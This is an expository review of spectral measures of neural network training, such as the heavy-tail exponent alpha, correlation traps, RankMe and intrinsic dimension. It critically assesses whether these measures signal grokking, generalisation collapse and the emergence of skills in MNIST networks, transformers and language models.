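Martin and Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation proposes that training steers a network away from overfitting even without an explicit penalty on large weights. They sorted weight spectra into "5+1" phases according to how strong this effect appears to be. In the random-like phase, the spectrum fits the Marchenko-Pastur bulk. In bleeding-out, a few eigenvalues extend past the bulk's edge, and in bulk+spikes they are clearly separated from it. In bulk-decay, the edge starts to turn into a tail, and in the heavy-tailed phase no edge remains. The "+1" is rank collapse, where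 one or a few huge eigenvalues dominate and the rest of the matrix loses nearly all its rank.

The clearest demonstration of these phases compared finished networks, although the word "phase" suggests stages that one network passes through in order. Martin and Mahoney trained a small image classifier at batch sizes from 500 down to 2. As the batch size shrank, the fully connected layers went from random-like to heavy-tailed, and accuracy on new images rose. Better networks in this series had heavier tails, but the series does not show that a single network's spectrum changes type at the moment it learns something.

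Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, assign values of alpha to the scheme. They consider an alpha above 6 uninformative because the decay is so steep that it leaves very little tail to study. Between 2 and 6, a smaller alpha tends to accompany a better model. A layer is ideal at 2 and may be overfitted below that. They report that 80 to 90 per cent of the layers in large, well-trained networks fall between 2 and 6, and that the best networks rarely have a layer below 2.

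These ranges come from an analogy with random matrices whose individual entries are heavy-tailed. If the density of the entries falls like $|w|^{-(\mu+1)}$, the eigenvalues of a very large matrix have a tail with $\alpha = \mu/2 + 1$. The theory's heavy-tailed class covers $\mu$ from 2 to 4, which corresponds to $\alpha$ from 2 to 3. The theory's upper limit of $\alpha = 6$ comes from fitting simulated matrices of limited size. Most trained weight matrices also lack heavy-tailed entries. Martin and Hinrichs find that a Laplace distribution, which has much lighter tails, almost always describes the entries well. The ranges therefore take their names from this analogy, but it does not explain why a trained layer should belong to one of them.

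Martin and Hinrichs try to supply that explanation with a theory borrowed from statistical physics. They treat a trained layer as a teacher and average over imagined student matrices whose spectra have a similar shape, which yields an estimate of how much the layer contributes to the network's accuracy. The derivation assumes that the directions in the tail carry everything the layer needs to generalise. It also assumes that the tail eigenvalues satisfy

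$$\sum_i \ln \lambda_i = 0,$$

which means that their product is 1. They found that both assumptions held best when alpha was at or slightly above 2.

This agreement is interesting because the definition of alpha doesn't force the product to be 1. But doubling every weight adds $\ln 4$ to each term of the sum and leaves alpha unchanged, so the agreement depends on how one normalises the matrix. The theory also takes the spectrum of a trained layer as input, so it can't predict when alpha will change during training.

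### How the fit works

Above a cut-off $\lambda_{\min}$, a power law has the density

$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{\alpha - 1}{\lambda_{\min}} \left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda_{\min}}\right)^{-\alpha}.$$

WeightWatcher starts from the eigenvalues of $W^\top W/N$ and fits this density in four steps:

1. It takes one eigenvalue as a candidate for $\lambda_{\min}$ and counts the $k$ eigenvalues above it.
2. It estimates the exponent from those $k$ eigenvalues.
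3. It measures the largest gap between their cumulative distribution and that of the fitted power law (the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance).
4. It repeats this for the other candidates and keeps the cut-off with the smallest gap.

The standard estimate in the second step, which makes the observed eigenvalues most probable, is

$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})}.$$

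Alpha is therefore 1 plus the reciprocal of the tail eigenvalues' average distance above the cut-off on a logarithmic scale. Its standard error is about $(\alpha - 1)/\sqrt{k}$, which comes to 0.21 for an alpha of 2.5 and 50 tail eigenvalues. Telling an alpha of 1.9 from the boundary at 2 with a margin of two standard errors would take about 324 tail eigenvalues, but many layers in grokking experiments have only 100 or 200 eigenvalues in total. The standard error formula also assumes independent eigenvalues and a cut-off fixed in advance. Neither assumption holds here, so the true uncertainty can differ.

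Papers that fit singular values instead of eigenvalues report different exponents for the same matrix. Since $\lambda = \sigma^2$, a power law with exponent $\alpha$ in the eigenvalues has exponent $2\alpha - 1$ in the singular values, so exponents of 2 and 2.5 become 3 and 4.

### Is there a power law to fit?

The four steps return an alpha for any spectrum, including one that has no power-law tail. Suppose the eigenvalue density falls like $e^{-\lambda}$, which is lighter than any power law. With many eigenvalues, the estimate is 2.1 if the cut-off is at $\lambda = 0.5$, 2.7 if it is at 1, 3.8 at 2 and 5.8 at 4. All four values lie in the theory's range for well-trained layers. If the cut-off moved from 4 to 1 between two checkpoints, the layer would appear to have improved a great deal even though its spectrum had stayed the same.

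Martin and Hinrichs show a fit to one layer of VGG19, an image classifier, in which two quite different cut-offs give almost equally small Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances. They call this "not uncommon". During training, a tiny change in the spectrum could therefore make the fitting program switch from one cut-off to the other, and alpha would jump. A sudden step in alpha is weak evidence of a real change unless the cut-off stayed roughly constant. Plotting $\lambda_{\min}$ beside alpha would show whether it did.

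In *Random Matrix Analysis of Deep Neural Network Weight Matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) concluded that a power law does not, in general, describe the large singular values of trained networks. Martin and Hinrichs argue that such negative findings are likely when researchers do not estimate the cut-off and the exponent jointly. Joint estimation helps because a poor cut-off can hide a real power law, but the best-fitting power law may still fit worse than an exponential or a log-normal curve. Only a comparison with such alternatives would answer the negative finding.

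Alpha depends on the shape of the matrix too. The eigenvalues of a long, thin random matrix lie close together, so their average logarithmic distance from any cut-off is small and alpha is large. For a matrix of pure noise, fitting all eigenvalues above the mean gives a limiting estimate of 2.5 if the matrix is square, 3.8 if it has four times as many rows as columns, and 6.1 if it has sixteen times as many. WeightWatcher would choose other cut-offs and get other values, but in Martin and Hinrichs's simulations, the fitted alpha of matrices with lighter-tailed entries also levelled off at a value that depended on shape.

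A layer keeps its shape throughout training, so this bias can't make that layer's curve change direction. But it distorts comparisons between layers, averages over layers, and any rule that applies one fixed value to all of them.

### What changes at alpha = 2

Martin and Hinrichs justify the boundary partly by a property of power laws. They write that the variance of the eigenvalue distribution is infinite when alpha is below 2. The integral that defines the $m$-th moment is

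$$\int_{\lambda_{\min}}^{\infty} \lambda^{m - \alpha}\, d\lambda,$$

and it is finite only if $\alpha > m + 1$. The mean ($m = 1$) therefore diverges at 2 or below, while the variance ($m = 2$) already diverges at 3 or below. A boundary drawn where the variance becomes infinite would lie at 3, in the middle of the range for good layers. The statement would be correct for the entries of the matrices in the analogy, whose variance is infinite when $\mu \le 2$, but trained weights do not have such entries.

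The behavior of the tail changes at an alpha of 2, even though every moment of a finite matrix is finite. When alpha is above 2, the sum of the tail eigenvalues grows faster than the largest one as the tail gains eigenvalues, so their ratio, the stable rank of the tail, increases without limit. When alpha is below 2, the largest few eigenvalues dominate the sum. At 1.5, for example, the sum is on average about twice the largest eigenvalue, however many eigenvalues the tail contains. A fall in alpha through 2 therefore resembles a collapse in stable rank, which researchers can track without fitting anything. This does not explain why accuracy on new data should be highest at 2.

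### Ten million steps on MNIST

The most direct test of alpha during training comes from *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, in which Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a three-layer network on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST for ten million steps. They made its initial weights eight times larger than usual and used no weight decay. Test accuracy rose rapidly after about 100,000 steps, long after the network had begun to fit its training data, and peaked at about one million. It then fell to about 50 per cent while training accuracy stayed perfect. The paper calls this late loss of generalisation "anti-grokking". It differs from "ungrokking", in which a network that has grokked loses the ability to generalise after researchers retrain it on a smaller dataset.

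Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, found a similar decline in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition with $p = 113$. They describe test accuracy as falling back to chance in both tasks, but the accuracies they report show a smaller drop. Chance is 10 per cent for ten digits and under 1 per cent for modular addition. Accuracy on modular addition averaged 68 per cent in the late phase.

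The table gives their alpha values, including those from an MNIST run with smaller initial weights.

| Network | Before generalising | At or around best test accuracy | After the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| MNIST, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| MNIST, average of the two | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| MNIST, smaller initial weights, average | 6.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
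| Modular addition, average of eight matrices | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

On MNIST, alpha falls throughout, with neither a peak nor a trough at grokking. Prakash and Martin write that the average is about 2 at the best test accuracy, but the value they report is 2.9, with a spread of 0.2. The average then falls to 1.1, passing 2 after accuracy has peaked, so in this network an alpha of 2 marks a stage of alpha's decline. They attribute this delay to the small dataset, which they think keeps the layers from converging until overfitting has set in.

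A control run with weight decay fits the theory better. Its test accuracy fell slightly after grokking and then stayed near its peak for a long time, while the average alpha levelled off around 2. With only one such setting, we can't tell whether alpha follows the accuracy or the weight decay.

The value of 0.9 for the first layer needs an explanation, because the standard estimator adds a positive number to 1 and so cannot return less than 1. The program may have used a variant of the fit, such as one with an upper cut-off as well as a lower one, or the value may be an error. Either way, it is hard to compare with the other entries.

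Prakash and Martin also use alpha to explain why the network memorises before it generalises. They argue that the second layer is already well trained at that stage, while the first, with an alpha of 5.0, is still underfitted. But the first layer is a 784 by 200 matrix and the second is square. For pure noise matrices of those shapes, fitting the eigenvalues above the mean gives an alpha of about 3.8 for the first and 2.5 for the second, so shape alone could account for much of the difference. Alpha was also higher for the less square matrices in the modular addition network. Before generalisation, its two 4-to-1 matrices averaged 5.1, while its six square or nearly square ones averaged 3.8.

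### Did alpha give a warning?

Prakash and Martin tabulated the same alpha values in their 2025 and 2026 papers but changed their account of when alpha falls below 2. In 2025, they wrote that the fall "directly precedes and coincides with" the drop in test accuracy. In 2026, they placed it just after the drop, although they still called alpha an early warning elsewhere in the paper.

The timing of alpha's fall also matches grokking only loosely. The paper reports that alpha falls sharply between 10,000 and 100,000 steps, coinciding with the improvement in test accuracy, but its own phase boundaries put the start of the rapid improvement at about 100,000. Alpha may have fallen before test accuracy improved, or it may have responded to the network fitting its training data, which happened over the same steps.

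They compared alpha with four other measures:

- The overall norm of the weights kept rising without weight decay, through grokking and the decline alike.
- Activation sparsity, the share of neuron outputs below a threshold, also kept rising, apart from a slight dip near the best test accuracy. The same dip appeared in the run with weight decay, where no collapse followed.
- Absolute weight entropy, $-\sum |w| \ln |w|$, fell sharply during the collapse. Earlier work had linked a sharp fall to generalisation, so here it would have misled.
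- Local circuit complexity, the change in the network's outputs after setting 10 per cent of the weights to zero, stayed low throughout the decline.

Prakash and Martin conclude that only alpha separates all three phases. Yet on MNIST alpha moves in one direction through grokking and collapse, just as sparsity does. A threshold at alpha = 2 separates the phases, and they set no threshold for the rival measures. They argue that theory supplies the value 2, whereas nobody knows the right cutoff for sparsity, but that argument depends on how reliable the threshold of 2 is. The comparison also left out stable rank and the spectral norm, which might have detected the same event without fitting a power law.

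### Modular addition reverses the direction

The averages from the second task, modular addition, do not support treating an alpha below 2 as a sign of overfitting. The network's alpha fell to an average of 2.02 around its best accuracy and rose back to 3.89 as accuracy declined. At the low point, four of the eight matrices were below 2, although test accuracy averaged 97 per cent. Under the rule from MNIST, where one or more layers below 2 signal anti-grokking, the network would have counted as overfitted when it was generalising best. During the decline, no matrix averaged below 3.17, although the accompanying text mentions selected layers below 2.

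Alpha alone also fails here to distinguish a network that has yet to generalise from one that no longer generalises so well, which is the use Prakash and Martin had recommended it for. Its averages before grokking and after the decline, 4.10 and 3.89, differ by much less than the spread between matrices.

Prakash and Martin argue that the modular addition network memorises its data very strongly in every phase, which distorts the fit. They note that the whole spectrum, not just its tail, looks like a power law, and that many matrices have only one or a few very large eigenvalues when accuracy is highest. The Fourier circuit explains those few large eigenvalues more simply. This network used three frequencies, each of which needs two directions. The circuit therefore accounts for about six large singular values in the embedding, and a power law is a poor description of six large values and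 a remainder.

The same network provides the best evidence that alpha can follow a real structure. Prakash and Martin took the Fourier transform of the embedding at three checkpoints, where test accuracy was 13, 100 and 60 per cent. The three frequencies together held 28, 89 and 12 per cent of the embedding's energy, compared with about 5 per cent if the energy were spread evenly. Alpha for the embedding averaged 2.81, 1.92 and 3.57 in the corresponding phases. It was therefore lowest when the embedding was dominated by a circuit that researchers can identify without singular values, and it rose when the circuit lost that dominance. Three checkpoints can't show whether alpha changed first, and any measure of how concentrated the spectrum is would probably have changed too.

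### Correlation traps

Prakash and Martin now rely mainly on another signal, which they call correlation traps. To find them, they shuffle all the entries of a weight matrix at random, compute the spectrum of the shuffled matrix and fit the Marchenko-Pastur law to it. A trap is any eigenvalue that lies beyond the fitted edge by more than the usual random fluctuation.

Such an outlier can come from a few oversized weights, or even one. Prakash and Martin prove that if an entry of size $a$ satisfies $a^2/N > \lambda^+$, the shuffled matrix must have an eigenvalue beyond the edge, wherever the entry ends up. They equate this condition with the BBP threshold, but the exact threshold is lower. For a square matrix, an entry half as large as their condition requires is enough.

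In the first layer of the MNIST network, the largest weight in magnitude reached −14.78 after the collapse. If the other weights kept roughly their initial spread, the edge for singular values would be near 7, so this weight alone would produce a trap. In the second layer, the largest weight was −4.68, about half the edge of roughly 9.2 and barely at the BBP threshold, so several large weights probably combined to produce the trap. Prakash and Martin (2026) write in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* that such combinations are more common than traps caused by a single weight.

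The name "correlation trap" is misleading, because shuffling the weights removes any correlations between them. A histogram of the weights contains the same information as the trap count. In defence of the method, Prakash and Martin argue reasonably that a threshold on the largest weights would be arbitrary and depend on the architecture, while the random bulk provides a natural baseline.

Trap counts separate the phases more consistently than alpha does. In the 2026 papers, neither MNIST layer has any traps before or at the best accuracy. After the collapse, the first layer averages 7.5 traps and the second has 1. In the modular addition network, the average per matrix is 0 in the first two phases and 4.9 in the third. In a third experiment, an eight-layer GPT-2-style model learned to combine two facts from an artificial knowledge graph into a third. Its test accuracy also rose and later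 declined, and traps appeared close to the minimum of its test loss.

There are reasons to be cautious about the trap counts. For MNIST without weight decay, the 2025 paper's table lists one trap in each layer at the best test accuracy, but the paper states in its text that there were none before the collapse. The 2026 papers give zeros for those entries and leave the others unchanged. With weight decay, accuracy barely declined, yet the second layer had one trap at the end of training, as many as without weight decay.

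Prakash and Martin use the run with smaller initial weights to argue that traps do not merely reflect growing weights. In that run, the norm of the weights averaged 17.5 before grokking, 16.8 during it and 27.6 afterwards, so the norm also distinguishes the last phase from the other two. Multiplying all weights by a constant changes neither the trap count nor alpha, so growth in overall scale is not a plausible explanation for the traps. However, they could plausibly result from a few weights growing far more than the rest.

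Traps may also distort alpha. If seven eigenvalues in a tail of 50 are replaced with outliers at 100 times the cut-off, the estimated alpha drops from 2.5 to about 1.8, even though the other 43 are unchanged. The fall below 2 on MNIST could therefore come partly from the oversized weights. In the modular addition network, Prakash and Martin attribute the rise in alpha to the traps. If traps can push alpha either way, we can learn little from its direction during a collapse.

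To test whether traps cause the loss of accuracy, Prakash and Martin replaced individual traps with random vectors. In the MNIST network, replacing one trap weakened a strong bias towards predicting the digit 5. But they report that removing most traps either lowered accuracy further or made little difference. They classify a trap as harmful if replacing it raises or lowers test accuracy, so a "harmful" trap can be one that the network is less accurate without. The experiments show that some traps affect the network's behaviour, but not whether oversized weights cause the collapse or accompany it.

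### A heavy tail in the wrong directions

Alpha depends only on a matrix's singular values, so improving the fit cannot make it sensitive to the singular vectors. If one replaces a trained matrix's singular vectors with random ones and keeps its singular values, alpha stays exactly the same, but the layer no longer does anything useful. A heavy tail can help only if the directions with the largest singular values match features that the task requires.

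For example, Prakash and Martin plotted the top input direction of the MNIST network's first layer as an image. It was noise before grokking, a smooth ring when test accuracy was highest, and a shape resembling the digit 8 after the collapse, which they interpret as a memorised prototype. Alpha fell while the useful direction formed and kept falling while the harmful one replaced it.

Martin and Hinrichs offer a partial reply by testing their theory's assumption that the tail directions are the ones that generalise. They keep only those directions and measure the error again. This connects the spectrum to what the layer does, but it requires test data, and alpha is attractive mainly because it can be computed without any.

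The task also affects the tail. In *Impact of Classification Difficulty on the Weight Matrices Spectra in Deep Learning*, Meng and Yao (2023) found that heavy tails were more likely when the classification problem was harder, for instance because the data were noisier. A network may then learn an easy task well without developing a heavy tail, which is hard to reconcile with one ideal exponent for all tasks. Prakash and Martin acknowledge that some very well-trained models have layers with large alphas and that nobody fully understands why.

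Values below 2 are just as hard to interpret in large models. Prakash and Martin found unusually many layers with values below 2 in OpenAI's open-weight language models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and they suggest that these layers may harm performance. They later found many traps in the same models, but describe this only as screening evidence. Without a test that links these layers to poor generalisation, the low values could equally mean that 2 is the wrong boundary for such models.

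### Was the line fixed beforehand?

Martin and his colleagues had proposed the alpha value of 2 before the grokking experiments, so Prakash and Martin did not choose it to suit their curves. The rule for using it changed, however. In 2025, an alpha below 2 identified the collapse. After alpha rose in the modular addition results, the 2026 rule required alpha to differ from 2 in either direction and traps to be present.

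Nobody has said how large a deviation from 2 has to be to count. In the MNIST results, the average alpha was 2.9 at the best test accuracy and 1.1 after the collapse. Both are 0.9 away from 2, so the new rule, applied to the average alpha alone, gives the same result at both points. In their third paper, Prakash and Martin count traps and no longer use alpha as a signal.

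## Do rank changes in language models coincide with new structures and skills?

In language models, the rank of the activations turns more clearly than alpha or any other spectral indicator. As measured by RankMe, it falls early in training, rises for a long time, then falls again, while the loss falls throughout. Researchers have linked both the trough and the peak in rank to changes in what the models can do. The strength of these links depends on how researchers determined when the skill or structure appeared, and on whether the rank would have turned without it.

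### The overall curve

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured this curve in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. Both are open model families whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout training. At each checkpoint, they fed the model 15,000 passages of web text and took the final layer's output at the last token of each passage. They then computed RankMe from the covariance of those outputs, which gives the squared version of effective rank.

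RankMe collapsed at the start, while the learning rate, the size of each training step, was still ramping up. An OLMo checkpoint from step 1,000 produced repetitive text that had little to do with its prompt. RankMe then grew two- to threefold, and later declined as variance concentrated in the strongest directions. Li and colleagues call these phases "warmup", "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking". The same sequence appeared in intermediate layers, and it persisted when the text or the number of samples changed. The larger OLMo model showed signs of further expansion and contraction late in training, so a long run may have more than one peak.

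They also fitted a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-a}$, to the covariance eigenvalues in decreasing order, and called the exponent $\alpha_{\text{ReQ}}$. It is easy to confuse with the heavy-tail exponent, but the two move in opposite directions. Under this power law, the number of eigenvalues above $\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/a}$, so their density falls like $\lambda^{-(1 + 1/a)}$, which makes the heavy-tail exponent $1 + 1/a$. During compression, $\alpha_{\text{ReQ}}$ rises, so the heavy-tail exponent of the same spectrum would fall.

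### How the phases were matched to skills

To link the expansion with memorisation, Li and colleagues compared the Pythia models with an ∞-gram model. An n-gram model predicts the next token by counting what followed the same few tokens elsewhere in a corpus. The ∞-gram version uses the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the training text. Li and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the probabilities that the two models gave to the answers to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. About 89 per cent of the ∞-gram predictions relied on five tokens or fewer, so a high correlation means the language model follows short-range word statistics.

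This correlation rose while RankMe expanded, peaked near the end of the expansion, and then levelled off or dipped slightly. It is a rare case of an independently measured quantity peaking near a peak in rank. Calling it "memorisation" overstates what it shows, because a model can match common word sequences without having stored any particular passage. The correlation also changed gradually, so its peak does not mark when a structure formed.

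For the compression phase, the main evidence is accuracy on the TriviaQA questions. Most of the improvement came in a steep rise that began around the time the ∞-gram correlation levelled off. Li and colleagues interpret this as the models learning to use long contexts. But TriviaQA questions are usually about a sentence long, and nobody tested how accuracy depended on the distance between the relevant words. The models may just have learned more facts. An all-or-nothing score like accuracy can also jump while the probability of the right answer rises smoothly.

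Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both the expansion and the compression, so it did not change direction when RankMe did. Li and colleagues still report strong negative correlations between accuracy and RankMe, from −0.64 to −0.89 in the Pythia models and −0.62 in the smaller OLMo model. Both quantities rose during the expansion, so the sign of the overall correlation depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase. The p-values imply about 20 checkpoints per Pythia model. Like Truong and colleagues, Li and colleagues calculated their p-values as if successive checkpoints were independent measurements.

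Li and colleagues tested SciQ again after removing directions from the representations. Without its ten strongest directions, Pythia-1B scored 0.849, about the same as the intact model's 0.838. With only those ten, it scored 0.225, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. They take this as a reason to prefer measures that use the whole spectrum. The result also casts doubt on whether compression produces the skill, since compression concentrates variance in the strongest directions and the model can answer these questions without them.

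### A peak without any context to learn

Li and colleagues offer an explanation of the curve that doesn't involve memorised passages or long contexts. They trained a small linear model to classify inputs with the cross-entropy loss that language models use. Some classes were much more common than others, as some tokens are in text, and the model had fewer feature dimensions than classes. Its rank rose while it became more confident about the common classes. The rank fell when the model began to separate the rare classes, because it had no spare dimensions for them and reused its dominant directions.

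In control runs with equally common classes, or with about as many dimensions as classes, the rank rose without falling again. It also rose and levelled off when squared error replaced cross-entropy. This was similar to the result in the deep linear networks with three modes, where the rank measures had a trough but no peak.

The toy model's inputs were mutually perpendicular, so learning one example did not help it learn another. Its data contained no sentences and no general rule to discover. Its rank still expanded and contracted, so a peak in a language model's RankMe could reflect a shift from learning common tokens to learning rare ones, rather than the formation of a new circuit. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, and the toy model does not show which explanation holds in a full transformer.

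RankMe changes again in training after the main run. Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, through three stages. RankMe rose while the model learned from example answers and from pairs of better and worse answers, then fell during reinforcement learning, which rewarded verifiably correct answers. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256. The fall in rank thus accompanied more reliable but less varied answers. Each stage changed both the loss and the data, so either change may explain why RankMe switched from rising to falling, and the switch does not show when a new structure formed.

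### Pythia-1.4B between steps 256 and 512

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, report a much more abrupt event at the start of Pythia's training. They describe each document, at each layer, by two numbers. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the average token representation in the document and the average in the other documents, and let $C$ be the covariance of the tokens within the document. Then

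$$u = \frac{|\delta|^2}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,C^2}}, \qquad d_C = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,C)^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,C^2}.$$

A large $u$ means that tokens from different documents are easy to tell apart. The other number, $d_C$, is a participation ratio. It counts the directions in which tokens vary within one document, whereas Li and colleagues measured variation between passages.

Song and colleagues computed both numbers for eight trained models from five families. In the deeper layers, all eight settled in a small region around $u = 1.08$ and $d_C = 117$. Most of the 156 networks with random weights drifted away from it, towards either very few directions or very many. Song and colleagues call the small region the working phase and used it to classify 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of deep-layer states inside the region rose from almost none to the vast majority.

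A second quantity changed in the same interval. Song and colleagues modelled the movement from layer to layer as

$$v_{t+1} = \alpha v_t + F(x_t) + \eta_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the position at layer $t$ on logarithmic axes, $v_t$ is the latest movement, $F$ is an average push that depends on position, and $\eta_t$ is noise. Here $\alpha$ is an inertia coefficient, unrelated to the heavy-tail exponent. It was about 0.54 before the jump and close to zero afterwards, so each layer had stopped continuing in the direction of the one before.

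They call this a phase transition and compare it with grokking and the formation of attention circuits, but they did not look for a circuit or test a skill at these checkpoints. The event is a change in geometry, and $d_C$ is one of the two coordinates that define it, so using the event to validate $d_C$ would be circular, like treating a fall in stable rank as a transition. Over the whole run, $d_C$ fell sharply, recovered and then declined late in training, like the RankMe curve that Li and colleagues found.

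The timing is also imprecise because Pythia's developers saved no checkpoints between steps 256 and 512. The result comes from a single training run. Position alone cannot identify a trained model, because 89 per cent of the deep-layer states were already inside the region at step 0, before any training. Song and colleagues exclude that checkpoint because its inertia coefficient was still high.

### Syntactic attention heads in BERT

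A better target is a structure that forms in BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads come to focus on words grammatically related to the current one, such as the object of a verb. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) call this syntactic attention structure, and in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* they tracked it in three training runs with different random seeds.

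Chen and colleagues measured structure and grammatical skill separately, without using singular values for either. For structure, they tested how well attention heads predict which words are grammatically related. A head's prediction for each word is the other word with which that word exchanges the most attention. They picked the best head for each type of grammatical relation and scored its predictions against parsed newspaper text. For grammatical skill, they used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable, and checked whether the model assigned that sentence the higher probability.

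In all three runs, the structure score rose sharply during a steep drop in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, then levelled off. The BLiMP score began to rise shortly afterwards, while the loss was still dropping. Learning-rate warm-up ended at step 10,000, so its end cannot explain the timing of these changes, though it might explain the timing of the early events in Pythia.

Chen and colleagues date each onset with a formula that finds the sharpest upward bend in a curve $f$:

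$$\mathrm{break}(f, \Delta) = \arg\max_t \big[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)\big] - \big[f(t) - f(t-\Delta)\big].$$

The formula compares the change over the next $\Delta$ steps with the change over the previous $\Delta$ and returns the step where the difference is largest. For a smooth S-shaped rise and a small $\Delta$, this step comes when the curve has completed 21 per cent of its climb, so the formula dates the beginning of a change rather than its middle.

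The choice of $\Delta$ limits the formula's precision. If a score jumped all at once, every checkpoint in the $\Delta$ steps before the jump would give the same maximum. In Chen and colleagues' example, $\Delta$ is 5,000 steps, half the length of the loss drop. Like the search for a steepest point, the formula returns a date even when there is no sudden change. On an indicator that falls and then rises, it would tend to find the trough. To find a peak, one would have to take the formula's minimum instead of its maximum.

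### A dimension that turns at both onsets

Chen and colleagues also tracked the intrinsic dimension of BERT's representations. The dimension fell steeply just before the heads appeared, rose until grammatical skill began to improve, and declined for the rest of training. This seems to support rank indicators, because the trough and peak fell near the two onsets, which were dated independently.

The measure, TwoNN, is not spectral. It compares each point's distance to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, with its distance to the second nearest, $r_2$. If the points locally fill a $d$-dimensional space with roughly even density, the chance that $r_2/r_1$ exceeds $x$ is $x^{-d}$. With $N$ points, one can then estimate the dimension as

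$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln (r_{2,i}/r_{1,i})}.$$

The TwoNN estimate depends on how points are arranged locally, while effective rank depends on how far the whole set of points extends in each direction. For example, points along a closed curve that winds evenly through ten perpendicular directions have an intrinsic dimension of 1 and an effective rank of 10. If the curve unwound into a flat circle, the effective rank would drop to 2 and the intrinsic dimension would stay at 1. The turning points in the TwoNN curve are therefore not evidence that effective rank changes direction at the same steps. The published dimension curve also averages only three seeds, which is enough to show a repeatable order but not to measure how much the timing varies.

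### Suppressing the heads

Chen and colleagues tested whether grammatical skill depends on these heads by adding a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $L_{\text{words}}$ is the ordinary loss, $D(i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention in any head from the first word to the second, plus the strongest from the second to the first. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between grammatically related words, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and each model was trained further on them before it was scored.

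| Treatment of syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, neither the structure score nor BLiMP showed a clear onset. This is much stronger evidence that the skill depends on the heads than a match in timing would be. The dependence is only partial, since these models still scored 0.67 on BLiMP, where guessing gives 0.5, and Chen and colleagues accept that a model can eventually find other ways to represent some of the grammar. Rewarding the heads made them form earlier but left the final BLiMP score unchanged and made the loss much worse. Across ordinary runs, seeds with a higher structure score were not better at grammar either.

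In the penalised runs, the loss curve bent at around step 6,000, which Chen and colleagues attribute to an alternative strategy that competes with the syntactic heads. When they lifted the penalty before this point, the heads still formed, sometimes earlier than usual. When they kept it on much longer, the structure score never spiked, even after they removed the penalty.

These runs would be an unusually good test of RankMe because the architecture and text are the same in every run, but the heads form only in some. If a turn in rank near step 20,000 reflects the heads, it should disappear under the penalty. If the turn instead moved to about step 6,000, that would suggest that rank responds to any rapid improvement in the loss. The penalty itself changes the attention weights, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would be stronger evidence than a rank curve that turns around the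 step when the heads form.

### A trough that comes before every hard skill

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, makes the most direct claim that rank signals a skill before it appears. Billa trained six small transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once. Each task had three levels of difficulty, giving 144 combinations of task, level and model. Billa computed RankMe from the final layer's activations on 200 examples of each task, this time without squaring the singular values. A model counted as having acquired a skill once its accuracy was at least 50 per cent for three consecutive checkpoints.

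The models acquired 142 of the 144 skills. RankMe dropped sharply for every task in every model during the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. The table shows when the smallest and largest models acquired six of the tasks at the middle level.

| Task | 405,000 parameters | 151 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two numbers | Step 400 | Step 100 |
| Copying digits | Step 700 | Step 400 |
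| Sorting digits | Step 1,100 | Step 500 |
| Addition | Step 5,700 | Step 2,600 |
| Modular arithmetic | Step 6,500 | Step 3,500 |
| Multiplication | Step 6,900 | Step 3,400 |

Billa classes the last three tasks as hard and calls RankMe a precursor if it reaches its minimum before the skill appears. At the middle level, RankMe was a precursor for all three hard tasks in all six models, and the result held with three random seeds. With all three levels included, it was a precursor in 89 per cent of cases in two of the larger models.

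This success rate is less impressive than it looks, because every task reached its minimum at about the same early time. Any skill that takes longer than 1,000 steps to learn will come after it. The learning-rate warm-up also ended at step 1,000, before all 18 hard skills at the middle level and 47 of the 52 hard skills that the models acquired at any level. The end of the warm-up, which the experimenter set before training, therefore does almost as well as RankMe over all levels and exactly as well on Billa's main test.

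Billa also searched for the minimum only within the first 10,000 steps, so the search would miss any lower minimum closer to a late skill. Billa's account is that representations collapse, recover and only then support the skill, but the test compares the skill only with the minimum and does not check the recovery.

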